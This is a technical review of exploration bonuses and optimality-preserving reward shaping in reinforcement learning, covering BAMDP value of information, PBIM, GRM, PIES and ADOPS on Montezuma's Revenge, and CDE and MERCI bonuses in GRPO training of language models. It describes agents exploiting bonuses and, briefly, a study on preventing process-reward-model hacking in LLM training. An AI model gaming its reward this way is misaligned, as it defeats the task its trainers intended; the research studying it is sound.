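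Their example is a caterpillar that hatches on a weed, where each meal gives a reward of 21. A nearby bush gives 150 per meal with probability 0.1 and otherwise nothing. Moving between the plants costs 5, and γ is 0.95. Staying on the weed forever is worth 21/0.05 = 420. If the caterpillar instead goes to the bush, stays if it finds food and otherwise returns, its expected return from the moment it reaches the bush is

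0.1 × 150/0.05 + 0.9 × (−5 × 0.95 + 0.95² × 420) ≈ 637

Counting the journey, the plan is worth −5 + 0.95 × 637 ≈ 600, so the caterpillar should go.

A simpler algorithm might compare fixed policies and choose the best one given the caterpillar's current information. It would value going to the bush and staying there at only 280, and the caterpillar would never leave the weed. The calculation ignores the caterpillar's ability to change its plan after seeing the bush. Lidayan and colleagues argue that Q-learning and policy-gradient methods undervalue information in the same way, and that exploration bonuses help by compensating for this.

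They split the optimal value V* of a BAMDP state into two parts:

V*(s, h) = V*(s, h₀) + [V*(s, h) − V*(s, h₀)]

where h₀ is the history at the start. The first part is the value of opportunity: how good it is to be in s with only the initial knowledge. The second is the value of information: how much the expected return from s has changed because of what the agent has learned.

The value of opportunity on the weed is 600. If the caterpillar has found the bush empty and gone back to the weed, its expected return is 420, so the value of its information is −180. If it has found food on the bush and is back on the weed, its expected return is −5 + 0.95 × 3,000 = 2,845, so the value of its information is 2,245. Looking lowers the expected return nine times out of ten, but the average value of information over both cases is about 63, so looking is worthwhile on average.

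The same distinction explains the noisy-TV problem. Watching random channels lengthens the agent's history and keeps its prediction error high, but the agent can't use what it sees to earn more task reward, so the value of information is zero. A bonus fails here because it measures something that doesn't vary with that value.

Penalties for surprise can fail for the same reason. They lower the apparent value of opportunity in unpredictable places, which helps a driverless taxi avoid erratic drivers. But Lidayan and colleagues observe that if the measure of surprise includes advertising screens, the taxi will make needless detours around Times Square.

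### Counting the states visited

A potential-based reward on the history has the usual form

F = γΦ(h′) − Φ(h)

where h′ is the history one step later. Almost any measure of what the agent has learned can serve as Φ. For γ = 1, information gain already has this form if one measures it as the fall in the agent's uncertainty about the environment.

A simple choice for Φ is the number k of distinct states that the agent has visited since training began. A step into a new state raises k by one and pays

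γ(k + 1) − k = γ − (1 − γ)k

while a step into a familiar state pays

γk − k = −(1 − γ)k

A new state therefore always gives γ more reward at that step than a previously visited one. With γ = 0.99 and k = 50, the rewards are 0.49 and −0.50. With k = 200, they are −1.01 and −2.00, so even reaching a new state gives a negative reward, but the difference is still 0.99.

A discovery also lowers every later reward by 1 − γ, because k is one higher from then on. Over n steps, counting the present one, the net gain from a new state is

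γ − (1 − γ)(γ + γ² + … + γ^(n−1)) = γ^n

For an agent that considers only the next step, a new state is worth 0.99. Over 50 steps it is worth 0.61, over 500 steps about 0.007, and over an infinite horizon nothing, so the potential influences agents with short horizons most. Lidayan and colleagues illustrate this potential with 50-step episodes, carrying k over from one episode to the next. Because each episode's return stops after 50 steps, the agent still gains 0.61 for a new state even if its critic predicts every reward correctly, whereas under PBIM it would gain nothing.

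### Preserving the best learning algorithm

In their first theorem, Lidayan and colleagues prove that an added reward leaves the optimal learning algorithm optimal in every BAMDP if and only if the reward is potential-based, with a potential that depends on the history. The proof that such a reward preserves optimality again uses the cancelling sum, now taken over the agent's entire lifetime. The history must record the task rewards but not the added reward, because the added reward gives no information about the environment.

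The theorem is useful when the learning algorithm is itself trained. In meta-reinforcement learning, an outer algorithm adjusts an inner agent so that it learns well in new environments drawn from some distribution. The outer algorithm maximises the inner agent's lifetime return, and shaping can speed up this search without changing its best solution.

However, the best learning algorithm may not end up with the best policy. If γ is 0.5, the caterpillar's plan to inspect the bush is worth about 14, while staying on the weed is worth 42. A Bayes-optimal caterpillar therefore never inspects the bush, even when the bush would have given it 150 per meal. A potential that preserves this algorithm will not make the caterpillar explore.

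The theorem also doesn't guarantee that the optimal policy stays the same for an ordinary agent that trains on one episode at a time. Such an agent compares policies by their return within an episode. The term left over after N steps, γ^N Φ(end), depends on what the agent discovers, so it can change which policy is best.

### Preserving the final policy

The second theorem covers this case by requiring that the potential stay below some limit and never fall during training. Then, for any ε above zero, there is a point in training after which a policy that maximises task reward plus added reward has a task return within ε of the best possible.

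A potential that starts at 0 and cannot exceed 100 can rise by 1 at most 100 times, or by 0.1 at most 1,000 times. Eventually the remaining rises total less than ε, and no policy the agent runs can gain more than ε by making discoveries. If Φ has stopped changing, the added reward on each step is γΦ − Φ = −(1 − γ)Φ, whatever the agent does.

One can see how this relates to ordinary bonuses by rewriting the added reward as

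γΦ(h′) − Φ(h) = γ[Φ(h′) − Φ(h)] − (1 − γ)Φ(h)

The first part is a lifelong bonus for new discoveries, and the limit on Φ caps its total over all of training. The second part is a negative reward shift that grows as the agent learns more. The theorem's guarantee for the task policy is therefore much like that of a lifelong count bonus that fades. It is weaker than strict policy invariance because it holds only approximately, and only after a time that is not known in advance. But before that time, the agent has an incentive to explore that a correct critic does not remove.

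The settled reward is a negative constant, so if episodes can end early, the agent may end them to avoid it, as with the pit. The proof assumes that all episodes have the same length. When lengths vary, Lidayan and colleagues add to the last step's reward all the rewards that the potential would still have produced by the time limit.

The potential may also settle because the agent has stopped exploring. If the agent has never opened a certain door, a policy that opens it could still earn a larger bonus and have a higher total return than the task's best policy. The proof rules out this case by assuming that the agent runs the policy with the highest total return. Such an agent would open the door, and the potential would rise. Algorithms such as PPO don't always find that policy.

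Finally, a potential that never falls cannot equal the value of information, because the value of information can fall, as it does when the caterpillar finds the bush empty. Under the second theorem, Φ can measure how much the agent has learned but not whether what it learned was favorable.

### Bandits and levers

To test the first theorem, Lidayan and colleagues trained an inner agent to play slot machines with two arms. One arm pays with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1, in random order, and the agent has ten pulls. They measured regret, the expected reward lost by not always pulling the better arm. Regret is 0 for perfect play and 4 for random play.

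Early in training, the inner agents switched arms too often. The designers therefore set the potential to the number of times the agent had pulled the first arm to give a reward, and set it to zero after the tenth pull. Across ten training runs, regret fell sooner with this shaping than without it, and the inner agents still converged to the optimal strategy.

When the outer algorithm received the same count as a plain bonus, it produced agents that kept pulling the first arm that gave a reward, which is sometimes the bad one, and never reached the lowest regret. If an agent has tried only one arm, and that arm rewarded it once and then failed twice, the odds are already 9 to 1 that the other arm is better, but the bonus still favours staying.

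In a test of the second theorem, a DQN agent had 100 levers to choose from, one of which gave a reward of 10 on every pull. The potential was the number of different levers tried, and γ was 0.9. Once an agent has tried all 100, the added reward is 0.9 × 100 − 100 = −10 whichever lever it pulls, so the rewarding lever remains 10 better than the others. Over 32 runs, agents with this potential tried more levers on average than agents that relied on random actions alone, and they learned to pull the rewarding lever every time. A plain bonus for varied behaviour, equal to ten times the entropy of the last ten pulls, made agents alternate between the rewarding lever and others.

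### Converting curiosity

ICM's prediction error rises when the agent faces the TV and falls when it looks away, so it can't serve as a potential that never falls. Lidayan and colleagues replace it with two potentials. One depends only on the current state and equals a fixed network's error there, much like RND with its training frozen. The other depends on the history and equals the best accuracy the agent's prediction model has reached so far on a fixed set of transitions, with some smoothing. Watching the TV cannot raise this accuracy indefinitely.

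They tested this on a row of eight states with the reward in the last one, using eight-step episodes and γ = 0.95. In the second and third states, the action "watch TV" moves the agent to one of those two states at random. The original bonus is η/2 times the distance between the predicted and the actual next state, so if the model is wrong by one state half the time, the agent receives an average bonus of η/4 per step. When η was 4 or more, Q-learning agents reliably learned to watch the TV and earned almost no task reward. With either potential or both, agents found the reward sooner than agents without a bonus and kept collecting it. Each condition had 20 runs.

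In this example, the fixed network's errors were set by hand: 0 in the first state, 1 in the next three and 3 in the last four. Moving from the fourth state to the fifth then gives a bonus of 0.95 × 3 − 1 = 1.85, while watching the TV gives 0.95 − 1 = −0.05 per step. The potential is highest in the half of the row that contains the reward. The experiment shows that an agent with the converted bonus avoids the TV, but the bonus helps it find the reward partly because of these hand-set values.

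In a larger environment, the fixed network and the set of transitions would soon become outdated. Lidayan and colleagues suggest updating both occasionally, between episodes, and keeping the set of transitions unchanged long enough for the accuracy to settle. If the updates continue throughout training, the total bonus need not be finite, and the second theorem applies only to the periods between updates.

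### Mountain Car

In Mountain Car the engine is too weak to drive straight up to the flag, so the car has to gain momentum by climbing the opposite slope. Each step gives a reward of -1, and an episode ends at the flag or after 200 steps. Lidayan and colleagues trained PPO agents with three rewards based on the car's horizontal distance from the bottom of the valley, with ten runs for each reward.

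The first was a plain bonus of four times the distance. Early in training it made the car climb further, but the agents later learned to avoid the flag. When the average distance exceeds 0.25, the bonus is on average larger than the penalty for each step, so agents get a higher return by continuing until time runs out.

The second used the same distance as an ordinary potential, multiplied by ten. This left the optimal policy unchanged, but the agents learned no faster than without shaping. Lidayan and colleagues suspect this is because the car gets a negative reward whenever it rolls back, which it has to do to gain momentum.

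The third potential was ten times the greatest distance reached so far in training. Rolling back does not lower this record, so the car can gather momentum without losing potential. Because the car sometimes sets a record by luck, the potential moves only halfway towards its new value at each step. A step that beats the old record by 0.1 adds about 0.5 to the reward. With this potential, agents explored further early on, reached the flag sooner than agents without shaping and did not learn to avoid it.

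### What the designer has to know

The theorems hold whether or not a potential helps the agent learn. In Mountain Car, both potentials preserve the task's optimal policy, but only the one based on the record distance helped, and Lidayan and colleagues chose it after working out why the current distance failed. Their choice relied on knowing that climbing further in either direction is a sign of progress. Even a constant reward shift requires some idea of how large the task's returns are, and Sun and colleagues acknowledge that they have no theory for choosing the shift.

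The ideal potential would be V*(s, h), which accounts for everything the agent might learn later. But calculating it means solving the BAMDP, and the solution would give the best action without any shaping. Practical potentials therefore use the quantity of information, such as the number of states visited or the accuracy of a model, instead of its value.

This replacement works when most of what the agent can learn is relevant to the task. Suppose instead that a TV has 10,000 different pictures and the potential counts distinct observations. The count is bounded and never falls, so the second theorem applies. But in episodes of 50 steps, the agent can watch new pictures for at least 200 episodes before they run out, and each new picture raises the potential as much as a newly discovered room. A designer could leave the pictures out of the count, but would have to know beforehand that they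 are useless for the task.

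## Montezuma's Revenge as a test of policy-invariant bonuses

The experiments on PBIM, GRM and PIES described so far used small grids and simple control tasks. In *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025), Forbes, Wang and colleagues tried all three on Montezuma's Revenge, with RND as the bonus. None beat plain RND, but a new method, action-dependent optimality-preserving shaping (ADOPS), had a higher average score than plain RND in each of the three versions they tested.

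Montezuma's Revenge is much harder than DoorKey. An agent in DoorKey needs about 36 steps to collect the only reward, whereas a game of Montezuma's Revenge can last thousands of steps, and the agent has to keep exploring after every reward it finds. Forbes and colleagues say that earlier tests had never used a task in which agents need a bonus to get reward consistently, but this overlooks their own DoorKey results, in which agents without a bonus hardly ever reached the goal at γ = 0.995.

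### How PBIM's final charge grows

On the last step, PBIM subtracts the discounted total of the episode's earlier bonuses divided by γ^(N−1), where N is the number of steps. Forbes and colleagues used γ = 0.99 for the bonus and allowed up to 4,500 steps per game. Dividing by γ^(N−1) therefore multiplies the total by about 2.7 for a game of 100 steps, 150 for 500 steps, 23,000 for 1,000 steps and 4 × 10¹⁹ for 4,500 steps. In DoorKey, where γ was 0.995 and episodes lasted at most 640 steps, the multiplier was at most about 25.

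Suppose the agent gets a bonus of 0.01 on each step of a 1,000-step game. The bonuses add up to about 10, but the amount subtracted at the end is about 22,900. Near the end, the critic has to predict a return of about −22,900, and a one per cent error in that prediction is larger than all the bonuses together. The amount subtracted also depends on how long the game has lasted. If the agent reaches the same screen after 500 steps in one game and 1,000 in another, the amounts differ by a factor of about 150, and a critic that receives only the latest screens can't distinguish the two cases.

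PBIM agents never scored a point, with or without normalization. Forbes and colleagues found that the enormous final reward saturated the policy's action probabilities, pushing them to nearly 0 or 1, after which an agent hardly tries anything new. They ran each version only once, which would normally be weak evidence, but the arithmetic gives good reason to expect the same failure again.

Normalization doesn't solve the problem, because the multiplier also applies to whatever remains after subtracting the average bonus. If the estimated average is too low by 0.0001 per step, the penalty after 1,000 steps is about 229. A higher discount factor would help more, since at 0.999 the multiplier for 4,500 steps is only about 90. But Burda and colleagues found that raising the bonus's discount factor to 0.999 made RND perform worse.

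### Why GRM and PIES also fell short

GRM can avoid the explosion by subtracting each bonus from the reward after a fixed delay of D steps. The subtracted bonus is multiplied by 1/γ^D, which is 1.01 for D = 1 and 1.11 for D = 10. D = 1 worked best in Montezuma's Revenge, whereas D = 10 had worked well in DoorKey. Even so, GRM agents scored significantly lower than agents with plain RND.

This result probably occurs because the critic learns to predict that the bonus will be subtracted on the next step, after which the bonus no longer favours one action over another. An exploding penalty can't explain it. In DoorKey, the bonus only has to guide the agent until it finds the goal, but in Montezuma's Revenge the agent still needs guidance after finding the first key. Forbes and colleagues similarly blame the older methods' requirement that the total bonus not depend on the agent's actions. Their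 experiment does not isolate this cause, since GRM also changes the size and sign of the reward at each step.

For PIES, Forbes and colleagues lowered the bonus's weight so that it reached zero halfway through training. The agents did well at first, but their scores fell rapidly as the weight approached zero and never recovered. The researchers conclude that PIES can either preserve the optimal policy or benefit from the bonus, but not both at once.

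This conclusion is too broad for a test of one schedule. A slower or later decline might have done less damage. But the result does show that PIES's guarantee implies little about performance. The agents trained on the task reward alone for the second half of training, yet they did not regain their earlier scores. When rewards are hundreds of steps apart, a policy that starts to miss them also loses the data it needs to learn to collect them again. Similarly, NGU's policy with the highest bonus weight scored more in this game than its policy with no bonus.

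### How ADOPS corrects the bonus

ADOPS changes the bonus only where it would reverse the task's judgement of an action. It needs separate estimates of the task return and the bonus return, which RND's two critics already provide. For the action the agent takes, let

G = (V_task + V_bonus) − (Q_task + Q_bonus)

Here V and Q are the critics' estimates for the agent's present policy, and Q_bonus includes the bonus b for the present step. G is therefore the amount by which the action falls short of the policy's average in total value, and a negative G means that the action looks better than average. The agent receives b + c in place of b, where

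c = min(0, G − ε) if Q_task < V_task

c = max(0, G) if Q_task ≥ V_task

and ε is a small positive number.

When an action is worse than average for the task, the correction lowers its bonus until its total value is at least ε below average. When an action is average or better for the task, the correction raises its bonus until its total value is at least average. If the total value already meets the relevant condition, the correction leaves the bonus unchanged.

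Suppose an agent chooses between two actions with equal probability:

| | Task value | Bonus value | Total | Correction | Corrected total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action A | 1.5 | 4 | 5.5 | −0.5 − ε | 5 − ε |
| Action B | 2.5 | 2 | 4.5 | +0.5 | 5 |
| Average | 2 | 3 | 5 | | |

The bonus makes A look better than B, although B is better for the task. After the correction, B is ahead by only ε.

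### Before the agent finds any task reward

Early in Montezuma's Revenge, the agent may not have found any reward. Suppose the task critic correctly estimates a return of zero everywhere. Then Q_task equals V_task for every action, so the correction can only raise a bonus. It becomes

c = max(0, V_bonus − Q_bonus)

If three equally likely actions have bonus values of 3, 2 and 1, the average is 2 and ADOPS corrects the values to 3, 2 and 2. The most novel action stays 1 above that average, so the agent keeps exploring. Under PBIM or GRM, an accurate critic would assign the same value to all three actions. With ADOPS, the bonus can guide exploration even when both critics are accurate.

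Real critics rarely estimate exactly zero, and ADOPS's correction depends on whether an action's estimated task value is above or below average. If an error puts the task value of the most novel action just 0.0001 below average, ADOPS removes its entire advantage. If such errors are random, however, the bonus still guides exploration at about half strength. Suppose that, whatever its bonus, an action is equally likely to appear slightly above or slightly below average for the task. If its bonus value is 1 above average, it keeps that advantage half the time and ends up at −ε otherwise, for an average of about 0.5. If its bonus value is 1 below average, ADOPS raises it to average half the time and leaves it at −1 otherwise, for an average of −0.5. A persistent error does more damage because it suppresses the same action every time.

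### Optimality without a potential

Forbes and colleagues first define an ideal version of ADOPS that uses the task's optimal values in place of the critics' estimates. They prove that it preserves the set of optimal policies, by ensuring two things in every state:

- All actions that are optimal for the task have the same total value, once the bonus is included.
- Every other action has a strictly lower total value.

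These conditions amount to strict policy invariance, unlike EIPO's constraint.

A reward can meet both conditions without being potential-based. Suppose we subtract 1 whenever the agent takes an action that is worse for the task than the best available one. Optimal policies never incur this penalty, and it makes the other policies no better, so the same policies remain optimal. But the added reward sums to a different total on a path with one mistake than on a path with none, so this penalty fails the equal-total test.

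This does not contradict the 1999 converse, which concerns a fixed added reward that must preserve the optimal policy in every environment. The penalty for mistakes depends on the task's values, so it would fall on different actions in a different task. ADOPS uses the same kind of information. Forbes and colleagues prove that ADOPS permits rewards whose discounted totals depend on the agent's actions, which PBIM and GRM rule out.

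Bahrpeyma also points out that, unlike PBIM, ADOPS does not require episodes to end and allows the bonus to depend on actions the agent takes later.

The ideal version is of little practical use because it requires the task's optimal values. An agent that had them could already choose the best actions.

### How small the margin can be

The ideal version also offers little protection to an agent that is only nearly optimal. For example, if an agent is one move from a goal with a reward of 1, γ = 0.99, and a TV gives a weighted bonus of 0.05 for each step of watching, then watching for one step reduces the task value from 1 to 0.99. ADOPS therefore lowers the bonus from 0.05 to 0.01 − ε, slightly less than the 0.01 lost by waiting.

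If the agent watches forever, the corrected bonuses total

(0.01 − ε)/(1 − 0.99) = 1 − 100ε

while entering the goal is worth 1. With ε = 0.0001, endless watching is worth 0.99. The agent can thus come within one per cent of the best total return and earn no task reward at all. Under potential-based shaping, the same policy would still fall short by 1.

This matters because agents in hard games do not reach optimal policies. The theorem allows ε to be arbitrarily close to zero, but an imperfect learner's protection depends on the size of ε, because a larger ε would make watching less attractive.

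### What the practical version assumes

The version that Forbes and colleagues ran uses the critics' estimates for the agent's current policy. Its proof assumes that those estimates are accurate and that the learning algorithm settles only on "stable" policies, meaning ones it would keep.

The TV example shows why an assumption like this is necessary. Suppose the agent always watches. Its task value is 0 and its bonus value is 0.05/0.01 = 5, for a total of 5. Entering the goal would give a task value of 1 and no further bonus. Since this is better than average for the task, ADOPS adds 4 to the bonus for entering the goal, which brings that action's total to 5. The two actions are now tied, so the agent has no reason to leave the TV.

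If the agent enters the goal with probability 0.01 at each step, the tie breaks. Its expected task return rises to about 0.50, and one more step of watching reduces this to 0.4975. Watching is now worse than average for the task, so ADOPS sets its total value ε below average, while entering the goal gets the average. The agent should gradually shift towards the goal, so always watching is not a stable policy. But the incentive to shift is again only ε, and ordinary errors in the critics could easily hide it.

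Neither PPO nor neural-network critics guarantee what the proof assumes. Bahrpeyma calls the assumption about stable policies "implementation-level" and lists it as a condition of the theorem. The review also identifies a general difficulty with added rewards that come from the learner's own estimates. These rewards change the policy, which changes the data the critics learn from, and so changes the estimates. Bahrpeyma finds no general account of when such a loop remains stable.

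A more basic problem in Montezuma's Revenge is that the task critic estimates the return of the agent's current behavior, not the best return the agent could achieve. If a risky jump leads to a room full of undiscovered rewards, the critic's estimate reflects only the risk. Once the agent has found some reward elsewhere, the jump's estimated task return may be below average, and ADOPS then removes any bonus advantage that would have made the agent try it. The practical version of ADOPS does not restrict exploration while the task estimates are equal, but it may do so once the first rewards make them unequal.

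### Phasing the correction in

Critics are usually least accurate early in training, and a bad correction can then steer the agent away from useful discoveries. Forbes and colleagues therefore also tested ADOPES (action-dependent optimality-preserving explicit shaping), which introduces the correction gradually. We can write the agent's bonus as

b + ωc

with a weight ω that starts low and rises during training. At the end of the schedule the agent still receives a corrected bonus, whereas a PIES agent receives none.

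Like PIES, ADOPES has no guarantee until the schedule is complete. In the TV example, the full correction under the ideal version is −0.04 − ε, so at half strength the bonus for watching is about 0.03 per step. That is still three times the loss from waiting, so the agent gets more reward by watching until ω is almost exactly 1. Fading the bonus instead would remove the incentive sooner, once the weight fell below a fifth of its starting value. ADOPES keeps more of the bonus for exploration but leaves the task unprotected for most of the schedule.

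A third version starts ADOPES with half the usual bonus weight. Forbes and colleagues tried this because PIES scored well early in training. They suspected that as PIES's bonus weight fell, it had passed through a value better suited to the game than the starting one.

### The results and how far to trust them

Forbes and colleagues compared the average scores of separate training runs. Each p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the two methods were equally good.

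| Method | Runs | Average score compared with plain RND | p-value against plain RND | p-value against PIES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain RND | 20 | – | – | not given |
| PBIM, normalized | 1 | zero score | not given | not given |
| PBIM, not normalized | 1 | zero score | not given | not given |
| GRM, normalized | 10 | lower | 0.009 | not given |
| GRM, not normalized | 10 | lower | 0.031 | not given |
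| PIES | 20 | not higher | not given | – |
| ADOPS | 20 | higher | not given | 0.000044 |
| ADOPES | 20 | higher | 0.038 | 0.0000024 |
| ADOPES, half weight | 20 | higher | not given | 0.000064 |

The evidence that ADOPS and its variants beat PIES is strong. Forbes and colleagues report similar improvements over GRM and PBIM. If a designer needs a proof of policy invariance, these results favour ADOPS in Montezuma's Revenge.

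The evidence that the three versions beat plain RND is much weaker. Only ADOPES has a reported significant advantage, at p = 0.038, and a common correction for testing three versions would require a p-value below about 0.017. If Forbes and colleagues used an ordinary two-sided t-test, p = 0.038 with 20 runs per method corresponds to a gap of about 0.7 standard deviations. A randomly chosen ADOPES run would then beat a randomly chosen RND run about two times in three.

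Half the usual bonus weight might suit the game better, in which case plain RND might also improve at that weight. The comparison in the extended abstract does not include plain RND at half weight, so a good score for half-weight ADOPES does not show how much the correction contributed.

The scores also don't measure policy invariance itself. Nobody knows an optimal policy for the whole game, and one agent can outscore another because it explored better, whatever its final objective. A direct test would use a task with a known solution, such as DoorKey, and check whether ADOPS agents still spend extra steps collecting bonuses before they enter the goal. Forbes and colleagues tested ADOPS only on Montezuma's Revenge, and the results may not carry over to other games. In Ali Taïga and colleagues' earlier comparison across 60 games, the methods that did better in Montezuma's Revenge tended to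 do worse across the suite.

### Work since the comparison

No one appears to have independently replicated the finding that ADOPS keeps the benefit of the bonus in Montezuma's Revenge where the earlier corrections fail. Bahrpeyma's review, published in August 2026, repeats the finding but adds no new experiment.

In *Preventing Process Reward Model Hacking When Training Large Language Models*, the same five researchers (Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues, 2026) adapt GRM and ADOPS to rewards for the individual steps of a language model's reasoning. They set γ to 1, so GRM no longer divides by a shrinking number, and subtract the episode's average from each step's reward. This removes the exponential growth that ruined PBIM. Their new version of ADOPS compares completed attempts at the same question and needs no critic. They tested both methods on already graded answers, so the results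 do not show how either would perform in a long game or during training.

Replacing RND with a different bonus may matter as much in Montezuma's Revenge as correcting it. Hou and colleagues report that LPM, their bonus for learning progress, reached non-trivial scores within 20 million steps, while RND needed 50 million. LPM has no guarantee of policy invariance. Their own implementation of NGU scored nothing in 50 million steps. NGU's original agents averaged 10,400 points after 35 billion frames, so the ranking of methods in this game can depend heavily on how long they are trained.

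*Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization* (2026) disputes the premise, shared by all these methods, that an agent should explore by learning a policy that maximises a bonus. The bonus for a place changes as the agent visits it, so the learning algorithm must keep adjusting the policy, which the paper argues is inherently inefficient. This objection applies even more strongly to ADOPS, because its correction also changes whenever either critic does. The paper proposes exploring with a tree search guided by uncertainty instead. If such a search can find the rewarding states, the designer can train the final policy on task reward alone and has no bonus to correct.

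## Exploration bonuses in training language models to reason

When a language model learns mathematics by reinforcement learning, the reward is sparse, much like in Montezuma's Revenge. The model writes out its reasoning and a final answer, and a program called a checker compares the answer with the known solution. A right answer gets a reward of 1, a wrong one gets 0 or −1, and the reasoning gets no separate reward.

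A common training algorithm is group relative policy optimization (GRPO). For each question the model writes a group of answers, often eight, and each answer gets an advantage:

A = (its reward − the group's mean reward) / the group's standard deviation

GRPO makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely.

This tends to concentrate the model on a few ways of answering. Suppose three of eight answers are right by algebra, one is right by geometry and four are wrong. With rewards of 1 and −1, each right answer has an advantage of 1, so algebra is reinforced three times as much as geometry. *Exploration-Preserving Policy Optimization* (Jin, Hamdaqa and Precup, 2026) describes this as giving an approach credit in proportion to how often the model already uses it.

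*Count Counts* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives figures for the narrowing. On Spider, a test of writing database queries, GRPO raised a model's accuracy from 69.0 to 74.7 per cent when the model gave its single most likely answer. But the share of problems the model solved at least once in 16 tries fell from 94.6 to 82.9 per cent.

### How writing an answer differs from playing a game

As Zhang and colleagues point out, the next state in text generation is just the text so far plus the token (a word or part of a word) that the model has chosen. The environment therefore adds no randomness. However, the model chooses its tokens partly at random and can keep writing strings that nobody has seen before, so it can generate novelty itself, like an agent holding the TV's remote control.

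As *Poly-EPO* (2026) describes, training on such tasks is often a single-turn problem in which the model gives one answer to a question and receives one score, so each answer is a whole episode. The discount factor is usually 1, so the delay from a longer answer doesn't reduce its reward.

Because of these features, potential-based shaping has no effect in GRPO. With γ = 1 and a final potential of zero, the added reward totals −Φ(question) for every answer to the same question. GRPO uses only the total and subtracts the group's mean, which removes the added reward. A bonus that makes GRPO reinforce one right answer more than another must therefore fail the equal-total test. The two methods below limit the size of the bonus instead of trying to pass the test.

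### CDE: a bonus for unlikely answers

Dai, Song and colleagues (2025), in *CDE* (curiosity-driven exploration), first tried counting. They converted each answer into a short code and counted how often each code occurred, but most answers fell into the same or neighbouring codes. They then turned to the model's own probabilities:

b = −(1/T) Σ log π(token t | question and earlier tokens)

where T is the number of tokens in the answer. If the model gave every token a probability of 0.9, the bonus is 0.11. At 0.5 it is 0.69. The total reward is

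r + ω min( |r|/κ, αb )

where r is the checker's score and ω is the bonus weight. Dai and colleagues set κ to 3 and α to 1, so the bonus before weighting is at most a third of the size of the task reward. With ω = 1 and scores of 1 and −1, right answers earn between 1 and 1.33 and wrong ones between −1 and −0.67. No wrong answer can outrank a right one. The cap also makes the bonus coarse, because all answers whose tokens have a typical probability below about 0.72 earn the same amount.

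Dai and colleagues prove that, in an idealised update, unlikely right answers gain at least as much in relative probability as likely ones, and likely wrong answers lose at least as much as unlikely ones. In their experiments, plain GRPO gradually made the model as confident in its wrong answers as in its right ones. With the bonus, the model remained more confident in its right answers.

### What the cap does not protect

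A model with full control over its output would always give a correct answer under this reward, and would choose the correct answer with the largest bonus. This property resembles EIPO's goal and is weaker than strict policy invariance.

In practice, the approach a model chooses may or may not succeed. Suppose a familiar approach is right 80 per cent of the time and earns almost no bonus, while an unusual one is right 70 per cent of the time and earns the full bonus of one third. Their average rewards are 0.60 and 0.40 + 0.33 = 0.73, so training favours the less accurate approach. At ω = 1, the bonus can outweigh a loss of up to 17 percentage points in accuracy.

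GRPO's division by the standard deviation weakens the cap further. In a group of eight wrong answers, half with a bonus of 0.1 and half with 0.3, the rewards are −0.9 and −0.7, and the advantages are −1 and +1. The less likely wrong answers thus get the same advantage as right answers do in a group that is half right. This may be useful on questions the model has never solved, since without a bonus all eight advantages would be zero. But halving the bonus weight ω also halves the standard deviation, so the advantages stay almost the same until ω is nearly zero.

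Dai and colleagues trained a model with 4 billion parameters for 300 steps under each of four schedules for the bonus weight. The staircase schedule keeps the weight high and then removes the bonus abruptly. AMC and AIME are American mathematics competitions, and the figures are percentages of correct answers.

| Bonus weight | MATH | AMC 2023 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
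| No bonus | 87.3 | 63.6 | 21.0 | 20.8 | 48.2 |
| Constant | 85.1 | 64.5 | 20.8 | 22.3 | 48.2 |
| Linear decay | 85.4 | 66.1 | 23.3 | 20.0 | 48.7 |
| Cosine decay | 86.7 | 68.1 | 22.5 | 21.5 | 49.7 |
| Staircase | 87.7 | 67.8 | 23.5 | 23.3 | 50.6 |

With a constant weight, the average gain disappeared, and the randomness of the model's choices kept fluctuating instead of settling. This is unsurprising because the expected bonus at each token, before the cap, equals the entropy of the model's choice, so a model can keep earning it by staying random. Dai and colleagues think the gentler schedules weakened exploration too early. GRPO's division may also help explain why the staircase schedule did best, since only a weight of zero removes the bonus from groups with equal scores.

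The evidence is modest. The staircase gained 2.5 points on each AIME test, but each test has only 30 problems, and the study doesn't report how much results vary between training runs.

Dai and colleagues also tried a bonus for disagreement between several critics, capped at a third of the size of PPO's advantage. With 16 critics, the average rose from 46.5 to 48.6. They did not reduce this bonus's weight during training, but the disagreement shrank as the critics were trained on more data.

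### Pseudo-counts for reasoning

Zhang and colleagues estimated visit counts with a "coin flipping" network. Each time the model reaches a state, the program draws a list of random numbers, each +1 or −1, and trains the network f to predict the list from the state. After n visits, the best prediction is the average of the n lists. The expected square of each number in that average is 1/n (1 after one visit, 0.25 after four), because the random signs increasingly cancel out. The network's squared output therefore estimates 1/n without any stored counts. The network is a second copy of the language model with a small output layer, so it can treat similar texts as similar states.

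Their method, MERCI, gives a whole answer the bonus

b = √( (1/l) Σ ‖f(sᵢ)‖²/d )

where l is the answer's length in tokens, sᵢ is the network's representation of the text up to token i, and d is the number of coins, here 20. The sum covers only tokens that pass three filters. The first keeps the 30 per cent of tokens with the highest novelty in each answer. The second drops isolated tokens and keeps runs of adjacent ones. The third removes content that has nothing to do with solving the problem, such as repetition, rare characters and Python code that the model has no means of running.

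MERCI then adds the bonus to GRPO's advantage:

A′ = min( A + c·max(0, z), A + |A|/2 )

where z is the number of standard deviations by which b exceeds the group's average, and c is a weight of at most 0.4. If z is 2 and c is 0.4, a right answer's advantage rises from 1 to the cap of 1.5, and a wrong answer's rises from −1 to −0.5. The bonus never turns discouragement into encouragement. But in a group that is half right, it can still favour an approach that is up to 25 percentage points less accurate.

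If all the answers in a group have the same score, every A is zero and the cap removes the bonus completely. MERCI therefore avoids CDE's problem with such groups, but it does not directly encourage exploration on questions the model always gets wrong.

The bonus also does not fade as counts grow, unlike an ordinary lifelong count bonus. If every count grows a hundredfold, every b falls to a tenth of its value, but the spread within the group shrinks by the same factor, so z stays the same. Only the schedule for c reduces the bonus. It lowers c from 0.4 at step 10 to 0.04 at step 200, but Zhang and colleagues stopped their GRPO runs on mathematics at step 120, when c was still about 0.18.

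Training was stopped early because longer training narrows the model's range. The table gives averages over six mathematics benchmarks for a model with 7 billion parameters. The model had 256, 16 or 8 tries per problem, depending on the benchmark.

| Training | Right answers (%) | Solved at least once (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO, 120 steps | 40.5 | 65.2 |
| GRPO, 260 steps | 41.0 | 61.6 |
| MERCI | 42.2 | 67.4 |
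| MERCI without the first two filters | 41.2 | 65.6 |
| MERCI without the third filter | 38.9 | 63.8 |
| MERCI, bonus added token by token | 39.3 | 63.2 |

(Zhang and colleagues print 65.8 for GRPO at 120 steps, but their six scores average 65.2.)

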